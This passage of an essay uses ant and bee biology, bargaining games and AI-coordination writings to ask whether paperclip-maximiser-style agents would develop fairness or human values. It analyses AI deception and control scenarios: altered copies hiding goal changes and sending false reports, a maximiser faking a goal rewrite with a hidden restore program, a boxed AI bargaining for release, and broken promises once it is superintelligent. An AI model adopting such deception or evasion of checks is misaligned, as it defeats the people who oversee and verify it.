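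This policing can miss a more serious threat. *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of socially parasitic ants* (Trible, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) describes a mutant line that arose in a laboratory colony of the same species, probably in a single genetic step. The mutants briefly have wings, like young queens, and lay about twice as many eggs as ordinary workers (0.43 a day compared with 0.19). They also do less work. In colonies with equal numbers of each type, mutant scouts started an average of 1.5 raids, compared with 6.75 for ordinary scouts.

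Trible and colleagues saw no aggression towards the mutants while rearing them. Instead, lower survival held the mutants back when they were common. All of them survived to adulthood when they made up no more than 10% of the pupae, but only about half did when they were in the majority, possibly because they had trouble shedding their skins over their wings. The study was not designed to test policing, so ordinary workers may sometimes attack mutants. But although raider ants kill genetically identical nestmates whose timing is faulty, they seem to tolerate mutants that lay more eggs and work less.

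How colonies begin also affects how far such mutants can spread. Kronauer and colleagues call mutants that escape reproductive control "social cancers". When a single queen founds a colony, these mutants usually do not travel with her. Raider ant colonies probably begin when a group of workers splits off, so mutants can go along. The paperclip copies could use the safer method by sending one thoroughly checked machine to each new planet. A mistake in the check would ruin an entire colony, but most colonies would start without altered copies.

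### The Cape honey bee

In South Africa, one lineage of near-identical Cape honey bees now destroys other bees' colonies. Cape workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into near-copies of themselves. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that they rarely do so in their native coastal region while their colony has a queen. Brunner cites a study in which Cape bees selectively removed eggs laid by workers, but also research that suggests otherwise.

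Cape workers behave differently inside colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, where they develop active ovaries and produce a scent like a queen's. They lay eggs but do not forage. The host colony loses its queen, dwindles and dies, and the invaders' offspring move on to other nests.

Since 1990, parasitic Cape honeybee workers have destroyed thousands of host colonies a year. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* reports that all the parasitic workers in the host's range descend from a single worker, whose clone has spread across about 275,000 square kilometres. According to the study, one clone could dominate because Cape workers vary genetically in their ability to take over reproduction, and selection in the host population favours whichever lineage is best at it.

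*Cancer*, a review that applies ecology to the disease, describes this clone as a lethal and highly contagious "social cancer". It also mentions that the Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, another species without queens, has a lineage of cheats that lay more eggs than other ants and do little of the shared work.

The Cape clone shows that genetic unity need not produce a lasting society. Its members have almost no genetic reason to compete with one another, yet they live off other bees' work until none of it is left. A lineage of altered paperclip maximisers could do the same. It could use the signals that the others trust, take their metal and let the factories fall apart, as long as its copies reached the next planet in time.

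### Malfunction, conflict and norms

The raider ants are policing their colony when they execute members whose behaviour harms it. But they are probably not enforcing a norm, because there is no evidence that they expect anything of one another. An attacker may only be reacting to an abnormal smell, much as an immune cell reacts to a marker on a tumour.

Each paperclip copy could check its goal against the master copy, expect the others to do the same, and help repair or scrap any copy that failed the check. This would be an enforced norm in a population whose members all intend to have the same goal. The copies would therefore need at least one norm, even if they had no present conflict, because their goals might later diverge.

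The norm can deal with malfunction or conflict, depending on what has gone wrong. A copy with a broken sensor still wants paperclips and would welcome repair. A copy that has come to want staples has also malfunctioned, but its goal now conflicts with the others', so it would resist repair, hide the change and send false reports. The executed raider ants are closer to the copy with the broken sensor, because they share their killers' genes and their fault gives them no genetic advantage over the rest. The winged mutants and the Cape bees are closer to the copy that wants staples, because their genes differ from those of the ants or bees they exploit.

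In enforcing their shared goal, the copies would treat the innocent differently than human courts do. Suppose a test detects 99% of altered copies but also wrongly flags 1% of unaltered ones. If one copy in a million is altered, testing a million copies will flag about 10,000 unaltered ones, and probably the altered one as well. A human court that punished 10,000 innocent people to catch one criminal would be monstrous. The copies would erase and reinstall every flagged copy if this led to more paperclips than letting the altered one multiply, and the unaltered copies would agree to it. They would not need a presumption of innocence, because erasure takes nothing they value for its own sake.

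Overwriting altered copies works only while there are few of them. If a lineage that wanted staples escaped detection until it held half the factories, the others could no longer overwrite it and would have to fight it or reach an agreement with it.

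## Whether differing goals give rise to fairness

If a lineage of staple maximisers took over half the factories, the civilisation would contain two kinds of agent that want different things but need the same metal. People who think that cooperation produces human-like values might expect fairness to develop then. Beren Millidge expects it only under further conditions, such as roughly equal power. Those conditions may matter more than the difference in goals, which might be neither sufficient nor necessary for fairness.

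Different goals need not conflict. An agent that wanted only steel and one that wanted only ice would have nothing to divide. But copies with an agent-relative goal compete for every spool of wire. A simple game about cake isolates this kind of competition.

### Dividing a cake

In a game based on the work of the mathematician John Nash, two players each demand a share of a cake without conferring. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise neither gets anything. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used the game to study how fairness might have evolved. In his simplest version, players can demand 1/3 (modest), 1/2 (fair) or 2/3 (greedy).

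| Player's demand | Gets from a modest partner | Gets from a fair partner | Gets from a greedy partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone demands half, everyone gets half. A player who switched to 1/3 would get less, and one who switched to 2/3 would get nothing, so this population is stable.

A population split evenly between modest and greedy players is also stable. The modest players always get 1/3. The greedy ones get 2/3 when they meet a modest partner, which happens half the time, so they average 1/3 too. A newcomer who demanded half would get it only from modest partners and would average 1/4. This population wastes a third of its cake, because two greedy players get nothing when they meet and two modest players leave a third unclaimed.

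Skyrms assumed that strategies spread when they do better than average, either because successful players have more offspring or because others imitate them. If a share *g* of the population is greedy and players meet at random, a fair player averages (1 − *g*)/2, which exceeds the modest player's 1/3 only when *g* is below 1/3. The final mix of strategies therefore depends on the initial mix.

In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) simulated players dividing ten dimes, starting from 100,000 randomly chosen mixtures of strategies. Fair division took over in 62,209 cases. In 27,469 cases, some players ended up demanding four dimes and others six, and in 8,801, some demanded three and others seven. The remaining 1,521 ended in more extreme mixtures. When they varied the size of the coins, between 57% and 63% of starting points led to fair division.

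Occasional experiments or mistakes can lead a population to fair division. The economist Peyton Young showed that if players very rarely try a demand at random, the population will spend nearly all its time at fair division in the long run. But getting there may take an extremely long time. Alexander and Skyrms point out that a population of 10,000 stuck with demands of four and six would escape only if 1,334 of those who demand six happened to try five at the same time.

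### Meeting one's neighbours or one's own kind

Fairness did much better when players dealt with neighbours instead of strangers. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid. Each played with the eight players around it, then copied the most successful of them if that player had done better. Fair division took over in more than 99.5% of trials, after about 16 generations on average. It failed only when the population started with fewer than 17 fair players.

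A fair player well inside a patch of fair players collects five dimes from each of its eight neighbours, or 40 in all. A player just outside the patch who demands six can collect at most 30, because three of its neighbours are fair players who refuse to give way. The fair player facing it still collects 35, so the patch grows. A player who demands nine can briefly do better, with 45 dimes from five neighbours who each demand one, but its neighbours then imitate it, and players who demand nine collect nothing from one another.

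Alexander and Skyrms also gave each player a new set of randomly chosen neighbours every generation. Fair division then took over in 6,833 of 10,000 trials, compared with 9,972 when the neighbours stayed the same. In both cases each player's goal was to get as many dimes as possible for itself, so the difference came entirely from which players met each other.

Skyrms had found something similar when players were slightly more likely than chance to meet others with the same strategy. Suppose a fifth of meetings are reserved for such pairs and the rest are random. Greedy players now meet each other more often, so the mixture of modest and greedy players settles at 62.5% modest, with both still averaging 1/3. A rare fair newcomer averages 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 1/2 = 0.35, which is more than 1/3, so fair players spread.

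D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, objected that Skyrms gave little reason to expect greedy players to meet one another. Fair players benefit from finding their own kind, but modest players do equally well with anyone, and greedy players do best by avoiding one another. If only the fair players seek one another out, the other two strategies return to an even split and the fair newcomer averages 0.3, which is too little for it to spread. If greedy players also avoid each other to the same degree, the newcomer's average falls to 0.25. In the paper's simulations, this avoidance made the set of starting points that led to the unfair mixture about 67% larger.

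They also doubted that a tendency to demand half amounts to a concept of justice. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* (2022) adds that the results change greatly once a model includes the genes behind each strategy. Skyrms described his explanatory claim as modest. He had called the model "perhaps, the beginning of an explanation" of where the concept of justice came from.

### When the two sides can tell each other apart

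The players in these models have no group identity, but paperclip and staple maximisers might recognise each other on sight, which can make fairness less likely. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor 2022) surveys models in which players belong to visible groups and can treat their own group differently from the other. Outcomes within each group are the same as before, but a third outcome is possible between groups, in which one group always demands the larger share and the other always accepts the smaller.

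Suppose the two sides divide ten tonnes of metal at a time, and custom gives the paperclip side seven. A staple maximiser that demanded five instead of three would get nothing, and a paperclip maximiser that demanded five would get two tonnes less. Neither side gains by changing its demand alone, so the custom lasts. It is also as efficient as an equal division, because the two sides never waste metal by making incompatible demands. Groups in one early model reached equal terms more often than unequal ones, but O'Connor reports that many later models produce unfair terms with high probability.

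Unequal power makes an unequal split even more likely. In these models, power usually means having a better outcome when bargaining fails. If the paperclip side can get two tonnes without an agreement, accepting three gains it only one, while a staple side that would otherwise get nothing gains three by accepting the same amount. The stronger side has less reason to learn to accept a small share, so it more often ends up with the large one, and it can then use its gains to become stronger still.

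Being in a minority can have a similar effect. If only 1% of the population are staple maximisers and agents meet at random, a staple maximiser deals almost entirely with paperclip maximisers, while a paperclip maximiser rarely meets a staple maximiser. The minority therefore adapts to the majority faster than the majority adapts to it. The minority often learns to make safe, low demands, and the majority slowly learns to take advantage of this. When high demands yield more on average, the minority can benefit instead.

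O'Connor also describes models in which members of the worse-off group can change the mark that identifies them. They then join the better-off group, and the unfair custom collapses. The tests that the copies might use to keep out impostors would also help to keep staple maximisers on worse terms, by making it impossible for them to pass as paperclip maximisers.

### Choosing partners

Players in the cake game cannot choose their partners. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argue in *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013) that fairness evolved because people could choose whom to work with. Someone who takes too much loses partners to those who offer better terms, while someone who takes too little attracts partners but gains less than they could. People who are equally good at the work and equally free to leave will therefore tend to share equally.

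Suppose two hunters catch an animal together, and either could find another partner willing to split the next catch evenly. If switching partners means losing a tenth of a catch, a greedy hunter can keep up to 60% before the other does better by leaving. If switching means no loss, the greedy hunter can keep only half. If no other partner exists, the option of leaving no longer limits the greedy hunter's share.

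This theory relies on competition for partners, so different goals alone would not be enough to produce fairness. Paperclip and staple maximisers that share the only iron mine on a planet cannot threaten to go elsewhere. Partner choice would also do little for staple maximisers that had no skill or metal the paperclip maximisers lacked, because the paperclip maximisers would lose nothing by refusing to deal with them.

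Experiments with people give some idea of how far fairness depends on social conditions. *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) reports that behaviour in three games varied markedly between 15 societies, ranging from American undergraduates to hunter-gatherers in the Amazon, the Arctic and Africa. In the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, which leaves both with nothing. The third game adds an onlooker who can pay to punish the player who divided the money.

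The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues linked this kind of variation to trade and religion in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010). They studied 2,148 people in 15 populations and measured market involvement by the share of calories a household bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering. Average offers in the dictator game ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly half. People in communities that bought more of their food made larger offers, as did followers of a world religion. Together, the two factors predicted a difference of more than 20 percentage points between people at opposite extremes. People in larger communities were also more willing to punish unequal offers.

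Henrich and colleagues concluded that norms of fairness towards strangers developed along with markets and large communities, and did not come only from an inherited psychology suited to small groups. But the results are correlations, so communities that were already fair-minded may have taken up trade more easily. The players were anonymous but came from the same community, so they were not complete strangers. Baumard and Sperber, with the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, replied that people with the same sense of fairness could make different offers if they understood the situation differently. For example, some may regard money from an experimenter as their own, while others see it as a windfall to share.

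On either reading, differing goals do not explain the variation in offers. People in all these societies have private interests that conflict with their neighbours', yet people in some societies offered strangers about twice as much as people in others did.

### Settling conflict by force, contract or merger

Agents with different goals can also settle their conflicts without any sense of fairness. Suppose the paperclip side and the staple side both claim the same 100 tonnes of metal. The paperclip side would win a war with 90% probability, and each side would lose the equivalent of 5 tonnes by fighting. On average, the paperclip side would end a war with 85 tonnes and the staple side with 5. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave the paperclip side between 85 and 95 tonnes. If each had an even chance of winning, the range would be 45 to 55.

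An enforceable contract makes the division of iron last but does not affect how equal it is. The meter that cuts off any agent taking more than its agreed share would enforce a 90–10 split as well as an equal one.

The two sides could also merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared this choice for AIs to the one companies face. Companies that trade pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, while those that merge pay to manage more employees with aims of their own. Two AIs could avoid both problems by jointly building a third, as two copies might do to guard against impostors, and having it pursue a weighted average of their goals.

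Dai suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one in this way. Minds that could not merge might rewrite themselves to share a combined goal, if a trusted third party could check that all of them had done so. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, he argued that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves. AIs with differing goals would then end up with a single shared goal, and any need for fairness would end once they had agreed on terms.

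### A merger with weights of 99% and 1%

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies how two parties might specify the goals of a machine they build together. The simplest method is to add up their utilities with fixed weights. If the paperclip maximiser gets a weight of 99% and the staple maximiser 1%, the merged agent maximises

U = 0.99 × (number of paperclips) + 0.01 × (number of staples).

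Suppose a tonne of metal makes a million paperclips or a million staples. Turning it into paperclips adds 990,000 to U, whereas turning it into staples adds only 10,000. The merged agent will therefore turn all of the metal into paperclips, even though staples have a 1% weight in U. It would make staples only from some unusual material that yielded more than 99 staples for every paperclip.

The staple maximiser would do better to ask for a fixed share of the metal, or for a lottery. Critch allows the merged agent to generate a random number at the start and use it to choose a permanent policy. A staple maximiser that cares equally about every staple would value a 1% chance of all the metal as highly as a guaranteed 1% of it. A lottery could be better for both sides than a fixed share, because the merged agent would need only one kind of factory.

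Fixed weights of 99% and 1% would produce a 99-to-1 division of the metal if each extra clip or staple mattered less than the one before. For example, if the merged agent maximised 0.99 ln *c* + 0.01 ln *s*, where *c* and *s* are the numbers of paperclips and staples, an extra paperclip would be worth 0.99/*c* and an extra staple 0.01/*s*. These are equal when there are 99 times as many paperclips as staples. But neither of the original maximisers has a goal in which each extra item matters less.

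Whatever form the agreement takes, its terms depend on what each side could get without it. Suppose the paperclip side has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 10% of all the metal. On average, war would leave the paperclip side with 89.1% of the original metal and the staple side with 0.9%. Peace would save the remaining 10%. If they divide this saving in proportion to their chances of winning, they end up with 99% and 1%. If they divide it equally, they end up with 94.1% and 5.9%.

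If the staple side built enough weapons to have an even chance of winning, both methods would give each side 50%. The two goals would differ as much as before, and only the balance of power would have changed.

Priorities can also shift after the merger if the two sides began with different beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate this with another cake, which a robot owned by Alice and Bob will divide. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, one will get nothing, but both prefer this arrangement because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

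The best agreement therefore changes each party's weight according to how well that party predicted what the machine observes. Suppose the paperclip maximiser gave some survey result a probability of 1% and the staple maximiser gave it 50%. If that result came in, their starting weights of 99 and 1 would be multiplied by those probabilities, and the ratio between them would become about 66 to 34. The staple maximiser would gain because it predicted the result better, whether or not anyone thought it deserved more.

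Merging may be harder than these calculations suggest. It requires goals explicit enough to combine, which AIs that learn their goals may not have. The parties must also agree on how much weight each goal gets, and Critch warns that if this is too difficult, they are more likely to build separate machines and compete. But if merging is feasible, agents with different goals could merge instead of learning to be fair.

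### Acting as everyone should act

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a way for moral behaviour to evolve among agents who are alike. Their *homo moralis* gives some weight to its own payoff and some to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. As Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) explain in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, it maximises

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

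Here x is the agent's own action, y is its partner's, and π is the agent's material payoff. The number κ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about what its payoff would be if both partners did x. When κ is 0, the agent is purely selfish. When κ is 1, it does what would be best for it if its partner did the same.

When its partner sends in the first paperclip version of the prisoner's dilemma, *homo moralis* values sending at 3 and keeping at 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ, because keeping would yield 5 million paperclips against that partner but only 1 million if both kept. It therefore prefers to send when κ is above ½. In the cake game, it would demand half rather than 2/3 even from a modest partner when κ is above ¼, because it would value the larger demand at only 2(1 − κ)/3.

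Alger and Weibull asked which value of κ evolution would favour. They assumed that agents do not know each other's preferences, and that a rare mutant meets another of its own type with probability σ and an ordinary member of the population otherwise. In a population where everyone sends, a mutant that kept its surplus would average 5(1 − σ) + σ = 5 − 4σ. *Homo moralis* makes the same calculation with κ in place of σ. If κ equals σ, *homo moralis* therefore chooses the action that is best for a mutant, so a mutant that acts differently cannot do better. Alger and Weibull concluded that a population with this value of κ is stable.

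On this account, the chance of meeting one's own type favours moral behaviour. The agents need conflicting interests, because π includes only an agent's own payoff, but they do not need different kinds of goal. Two machines that each want to make the paperclips themselves would fit the model well.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) dispute the result in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, giving a counterexample to the original theorem. In their game, partners produce something together, and each partner's effort lowers its own payoff. When σ is ½, *homo moralis* chooses an effort of 1.5 and earns 3.75. A mutant that chooses 1.45 or 1.55 by coin toss can earn about 3.7512, so it can invade. They regard this as a minor failure, which the theorem can avoid by excluding some mutants.

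Akdeniz and colleagues' larger objection is that ordinary altruists do at least as well as *homo moralis*. An altruist maximises π(x, y) + α × π(y, x), which is its own payoff plus a fraction α of its partner's. In many games it behaves like *homo moralis* when α and κ both equal σ. Alger and Weibull had suggested that moral agents would win where the two behave differently. Akdeniz and colleagues found the opposite once they allowed partners to randomise or take different roles.

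In the earlier example of the efficient furnace, one factory makes 7 million paperclips if it gets all the steel and coal, but each makes 3 million if they share. Suppose σ is 1, so that agents meet only their own type. *Homo moralis* compares "everyone sends" with "everyone keeps" and sends, so each factory makes 3 million. Two altruists count both factories' output equally, so they can let one factory have everything. If chance decides which, they average 3.5 million each and do better than *Homo moralis*. *Homo moralis* can match them if it can imagine everyone following the rule "send in the first role and keep in the second", but then the two types behave the same way.

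When α is 1, the altruist's goal is the two factories' total output, which in a population of two is the same as the copies' agent-neutral goal. Agents who meet only their own kind may therefore evolve towards a common interest in which equal shares don't matter. Akdeniz and colleagues also found that evidence from other species gave the theory mixed support at best. Humans are not unusually closely related to their neighbours, and they often treat unrelated people morally. They are also better than other animals at working out what others want, whereas preferences are hidden in the model.

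### A simulated society of unlike agents

In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate hunter-gatherers who could hunt together, share food, talk, rob, fight and reproduce. All the agents valued survival and reproduction, but each had one of four dispositions. Universal agents helped everyone, reciprocal agents helped those who helped in return, kin-focused agents helped only their families, and selfish agents helped nobody, not even their own offspring.

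Each run began with two agents of each type, and offspring inherited their parents' type. For each type, Zhou and colleagues counted the runs in which at least one agent was alive at step 80.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
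| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Every setting began with the same mix of dispositions, but the most successful type depended on conditions. When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents did best by accepting help from the others and putting their own surplus into their families. When it was scarce, reciprocal agents did best by forming hunting parties and excluding those who gave nothing back. When agents could not see each other's types, universal agents survived in every run. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these agents gained because others never mistook them for enemies.

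The selfish agents all had the same disposition, but this did not help them cooperate. When food was scarce, they attacked each other first because they saw their own type as direct competitors, so their likeness made them more dangerous to each other. They are the simulation's clearest case of agents with identical agent-relative goals.

Most settings had only four runs, so a difference of one or two survivals means little. The simulation also cannot show fairness arising from scratch, because Zhou and colleagues told the agents how to treat others, and the underlying models had learned from human writing. It tests which existing dispositions survive. The environment also favoured cooperation, since hunting in groups was safer and more successful than hunting alone.

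### Power and repeated dealing

The same two agents can also play the cake game repeatedly. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser divide a delivery of metal every day, and by custom the paperclip maximiser takes 2/3. If the staple maximiser demands half, neither gets anything that day, so it loses the 1/3 it would have had. If the paperclip maximiser gives in from the next day on, the staple maximiser gains 1/6 of a delivery each day. Holding out for one day is worthwhile if the staple maximiser expects more than two further deliveries, but if the two will never deal again, it should take the 1/3.

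Repeated dealing does not guarantee equal shares. The paperclip maximiser can also hold out, hoping the staple maximiser will give in first. The outcome then partly depends on which of them can wait longer. If the staple maximiser needs today's metal to keep its machines running and the paperclip maximiser has a year's supply in storage, the unequal custom will probably survive. If their reserves are equal, neither has this advantage, and a demand for more than half is harder to sustain. Access to other partners helps a maximiser in much the same way as reserves do, because it loses less by refusing a bad offer.

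Replacing the staple maximiser with a second agent that wants to make the paperclips itself would leave every number in this example unchanged. The result depends on both agents wanting the same metal for incompatible uses, having roughly equal power and expecting to deal again. Differing goals can cause the conflict, but so can identical agent-relative goals. If the two agents were exact copies in identical positions, equal division would be even easier to reach, because they would always make the same demand, and half is the best of the three possible demands for both to make.

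## Whether norms between unlike agents are human values

A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser that split every delivery of metal in half, and never lie about its weight, would seem fair and honest. Whether they have acquired human values depends on whether having such values means caring about others, following norms or just behaving decently. The two maximisers behave decently, at least when they divide metal. Yudkowsky devised an example in which an agent could behave decently towards humans while caring nothing for them.

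### Lives against paperclips

Yudkowsky thought the usual story about the prisoner's dilemma misleads people because they have to pretend not to care about their partner in crime. But people have inherited a sense of fairness and sympathy from ancestors who dealt with each other repeatedly, and they cannot switch it off. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, he replaced one prisoner with an agent whose gains mean nothing to humans.

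Four billion people have a fatal disease, and only a substance called S can cure it. Humans can produce S only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another universe, which wants to turn S into paperclips. The two sides have never met and will never meet again. The maximiser cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans cannot bribe it with paperclips made in theirs. Each side has one chance to seize extra S, but seizing it destroys some.

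| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser seizes S |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | No lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans seize S | 3 billion lives, no paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Whatever the other side does, humans save a billion more lives by seizing S, and the maximiser gains one more paperclip by seizing it. Yet both sides prefer mutual cooperation to both seizing S. Yudkowsky added that the maximiser feels neither pleasure nor pain, so sparing its feelings is no reason for humans to cooperate. He did not say what humans should do, and pointed out in the comments that he had never said he would defect.

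The two sides might cooperate if each could examine how the other makes decisions. Suppose this makes their choices match with probability *p*. Humans who cooperate then save 2*p* billion lives on average, and humans who seize S save *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p* billion. Cooperating is better when *p* is above ¾, and the same calculation applies to the maximiser's paperclips. As with exact copies, philosophers disagree about whether a match between choices is a reason to act. But if both sides treated it as one, they would share S even though the maximiser cared nothing about human deaths and the humans cared nothing about paperclips.

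### Why the weak may gain nothing

An agent that reasons in this way cooperates only when its choice makes a difference to what it gets. Philosophers often illustrate this with two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, taking one box yields *q* million dollars on average, and taking both yields (1 − *q*) million dollars plus $1,000. Taking one box is better when *q* is above 50.05%, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. But if somebody filled the boxes without predicting the agent's choice, the same agent would take both.

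A paperclip maximiser would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock "cooperates" whatever the maximiser does. People who trust a maximiser without being able to read its intentions are in much the same position as the rock. Suppose they have one locked in a computer and offer to release it in return for half the universe. They study its program, decide there is a 50% chance that it will keep the deal, and release it because an expected quarter of the universe seems better than what the next AI would offer. But they would also have released a cheat whose program looked the same to them. By keeping the deal, the maximiser would therefore give up half its paperclips and gain nothing.

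The bargain works only if people understand the maximiser well enough to release it if it would honour its side and keep it locked up otherwise. People who understood it that well might well be able to build an AI that wanted to help them, and then they would not need the bargain.

Promises made by a weak AI face a similar problem. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an AI would have no practical reason to keep such a promise once it was superintelligent. Training it on examples of kept promises might not help, because it might come to value something only loosely related to keeping promises, just as humans came to like ice cream although evolution selected them for having children.

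Weaker parties can benefit from a stronger agent's self-interest. Thompson (2025) applies economic models to a superintelligence that wants to acquire as much as it can. If humans can flee to rival AIs, competition limits how much each AI takes from them. If one AI has a monopoly, it has a stake in what humans produce, so it behaves more like an autocrat than a looter. If it has no long-term stake, humans can still give it a reason to trade by threatening to withhold future output. All three cases depend on humans having something to offer, so an AI that could produce everything more efficiently without them would have no such reason for restraint.

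Powerful onlookers might also protect the weak. Suppose a share *r* of a maximiser's many partners are like the rock. The rest are judges, who cooperate only with agents that cooperate with everyone, including the rocks. With the paperclip payoffs in the table, a maximiser that always cooperates gets 2 per meeting. One that exploits the rocks gets 3 from each rock but only 1 from each judge, an average of 1 + 2*r*. Always cooperating is better if fewer than half of its partners are rocks. But if the rocks own most of the universe, the judges may not be able to offer the maximiser as much as it would gain by exploiting the rocks.

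### Drives and strategies

Millidge regards values as learned shortcuts for cooperating. Steven Byrnes replied that cooperation for the sake of some further goal is not a value, even when it has become a habit. He thought Millidge's account conflates two distinctions. The first is between wanting something for its own sake and doing it because it is useful. The second is between using a strategy worked out earlier and working one out on the spot. A learned shortcut is a strategy worked out earlier, but it is still followed because it is useful.

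Byrnes considered such shortcuts extremely fragile. As a child, he learned to ask his parents to drive him places, and he stopped almost as soon as this no longer served him. He used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched after a little thought when someone suggested a better one. He has walked the same way for decades but would change his gait immediately if he had to wear high heels. Dropping a habit like this takes no special intelligence, so he denied that allies who cooperate out of habit are real friends.

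Aristotle drew a related distinction between friendships of pleasure, utility and virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains these as loving a friend for being enjoyable company, useful or of good character. The two maximisers do not have even a friendship of utility in this sense, because neither has any affection for the other.

Millidge mostly agreed with Byrnes. He said competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but does not always do so. He still thought many different starting points might lead to cooperation, but conceded that "this cooperation doesn't have to involve humans" and need not lead to values that people would consider good. Another commenter compared such agents to companies, which have reputations and make agreements. Companies are useful, but the commenter did not care about them for their own sake and thought a world containing nothing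 else would be dead. Calling the norms of such agents human values might therefore be "a sleight of hand".

The concession weakens the claim that selection usually produces human-like values. Selection might produce agents that are scrupulously honest with one another and do not care about anyone outside their group.

However, Byrnes's examples do not show how fragile a disposition must be. He chose habits that are easy to replace and that fail in obvious ways. He also matched final values with what evolved and instrumental values with what an individual learns, but a learned value can become final. A man might at first be kind to his partner's child only to please his partner, and end up loving the child. His love would be learned and would have begun as a strategy, but he would not stop loving the child if the relationship ended.

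### When a disposition could become a value

Limited computing power gives an agent a reason to have fixed dispositions. Suppose checking whether it can safely cheat on a deal uses resources that could have made 1 paperclip, and one deal in 500 offers a safe gain of 100 paperclips. Checking every deal gains an average of only 0.2 paperclips per deal, so the agent does better to keep its word without checking. It would then behave like an honest trader, even when it could have cheated safely. But if better hardware reduced the resources used by each check to the equivalent of 0.1 paperclips, the agent would do better to check every deal and cheat whenever it was safe.

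A disposition might be more secure if others could detect it. Soares describes this view in *niceness is unnatural* but rejects it. On this view, humans are fairly good at recognising people who want to make deals but don't care about their partners, and such people do worse as a result. Sociopaths have not taken over the human population, which suggests that verifiably caring about others is an advantage. An AI that developed among other agents might come to care about them for the same reason.

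Soares replies that kindness is only one way to win allies. An agent could also build a record of honesty, make its mind easy to read or merge with its allies. Even an agent that adopted some of its partners' aims would have to decide how much weight to give them, how long to be patient and what to count as cheating. Different answers might produce something that humans would not recognise as kindness. Empathy may also depend on how human brains work. If people understand others using the same brain machinery they use to understand themselves, imagining someone else's pain can easily be painful. An AI with a different design might understand that pain without feeling any itself.

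He also doubts that such kindness would survive reflection. An AI might notice that it is kind only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. It could resolve the inconsistency by extending its kindness to people it cannot see, but it could equally well decide that the kindness was a mistake. These are reasons to doubt that human-like kindness is likely, but they do not rule it out.

An agent might give itself a new final value to win trust. Suppose Alice can do the maximiser a favour that would gain it 10 paperclips, and it promises her a reward that would leave it with 3 fewer. Once she has done the favour, giving her the reward would only reduce the number of paperclips, so the maximiser won't do it. Alice foresees this and doesn't do the favour. Now suppose the maximiser first rewrites its goal so that breaking a promise counts as badly as losing 5 paperclips, and lets Alice inspect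 the change. It will now keep its promise, so she does the favour, and it ends up with 7 more paperclips.

Arbital's maximiser would refuse to rewrite its goal because it would expect fewer paperclips if it did. Here the rewrite leads to more paperclips, so the same reasoning favours rewriting. This can happen only if how other agents treat the maximiser affects how many paperclips it gets, and if they can see at least part of its goal. A maximiser powerful enough to ignore everyone else would have no reason to change its goal.

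The new maximiser is a better candidate for having values than Byrnes's creature of habit. It wants to keep its promises for their own sake, within limits. It would still pay Alice if she lost all her power the next day, even after noticing that payment no longer led to more paperclips. If it had instead changed itself to give weight to Alice's welfare, it would care about her for her own sake, even if its reasons for the change were purely calculating.

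But the original maximiser would do even better if it could merely appear to change. It might hide a program that would later restore its old goal, and suspicious partners would look for one. After a genuine change, the maximiser would look for one too, because it would no longer want its old goal back.

An agent also would not always benefit from making itself honest. Suppose it guards a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will destroy the castle if they know it is weak, leave it alone if they know it is strong, and raid the surrounding fields if they cannot tell. An agent that cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so attackers will infer from its silence that the castle is weak. They learn nothing from a known liar, so they only raid its fields. If an agent loses 100 when its castle is destroyed and 10 when its fields are raided, the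 honest agent loses 50 on average and the liar loses 10.

An agent could also make itself unable to bear receiving less than 80% of any joint gain. A partner with an ordinary goal might then accept the remaining 20%, but two agents that had both made this change would reach no agreement and get nothing. Rewriting goals can therefore produce final values that resemble stubbornness or spite as well as ones that resemble honesty.

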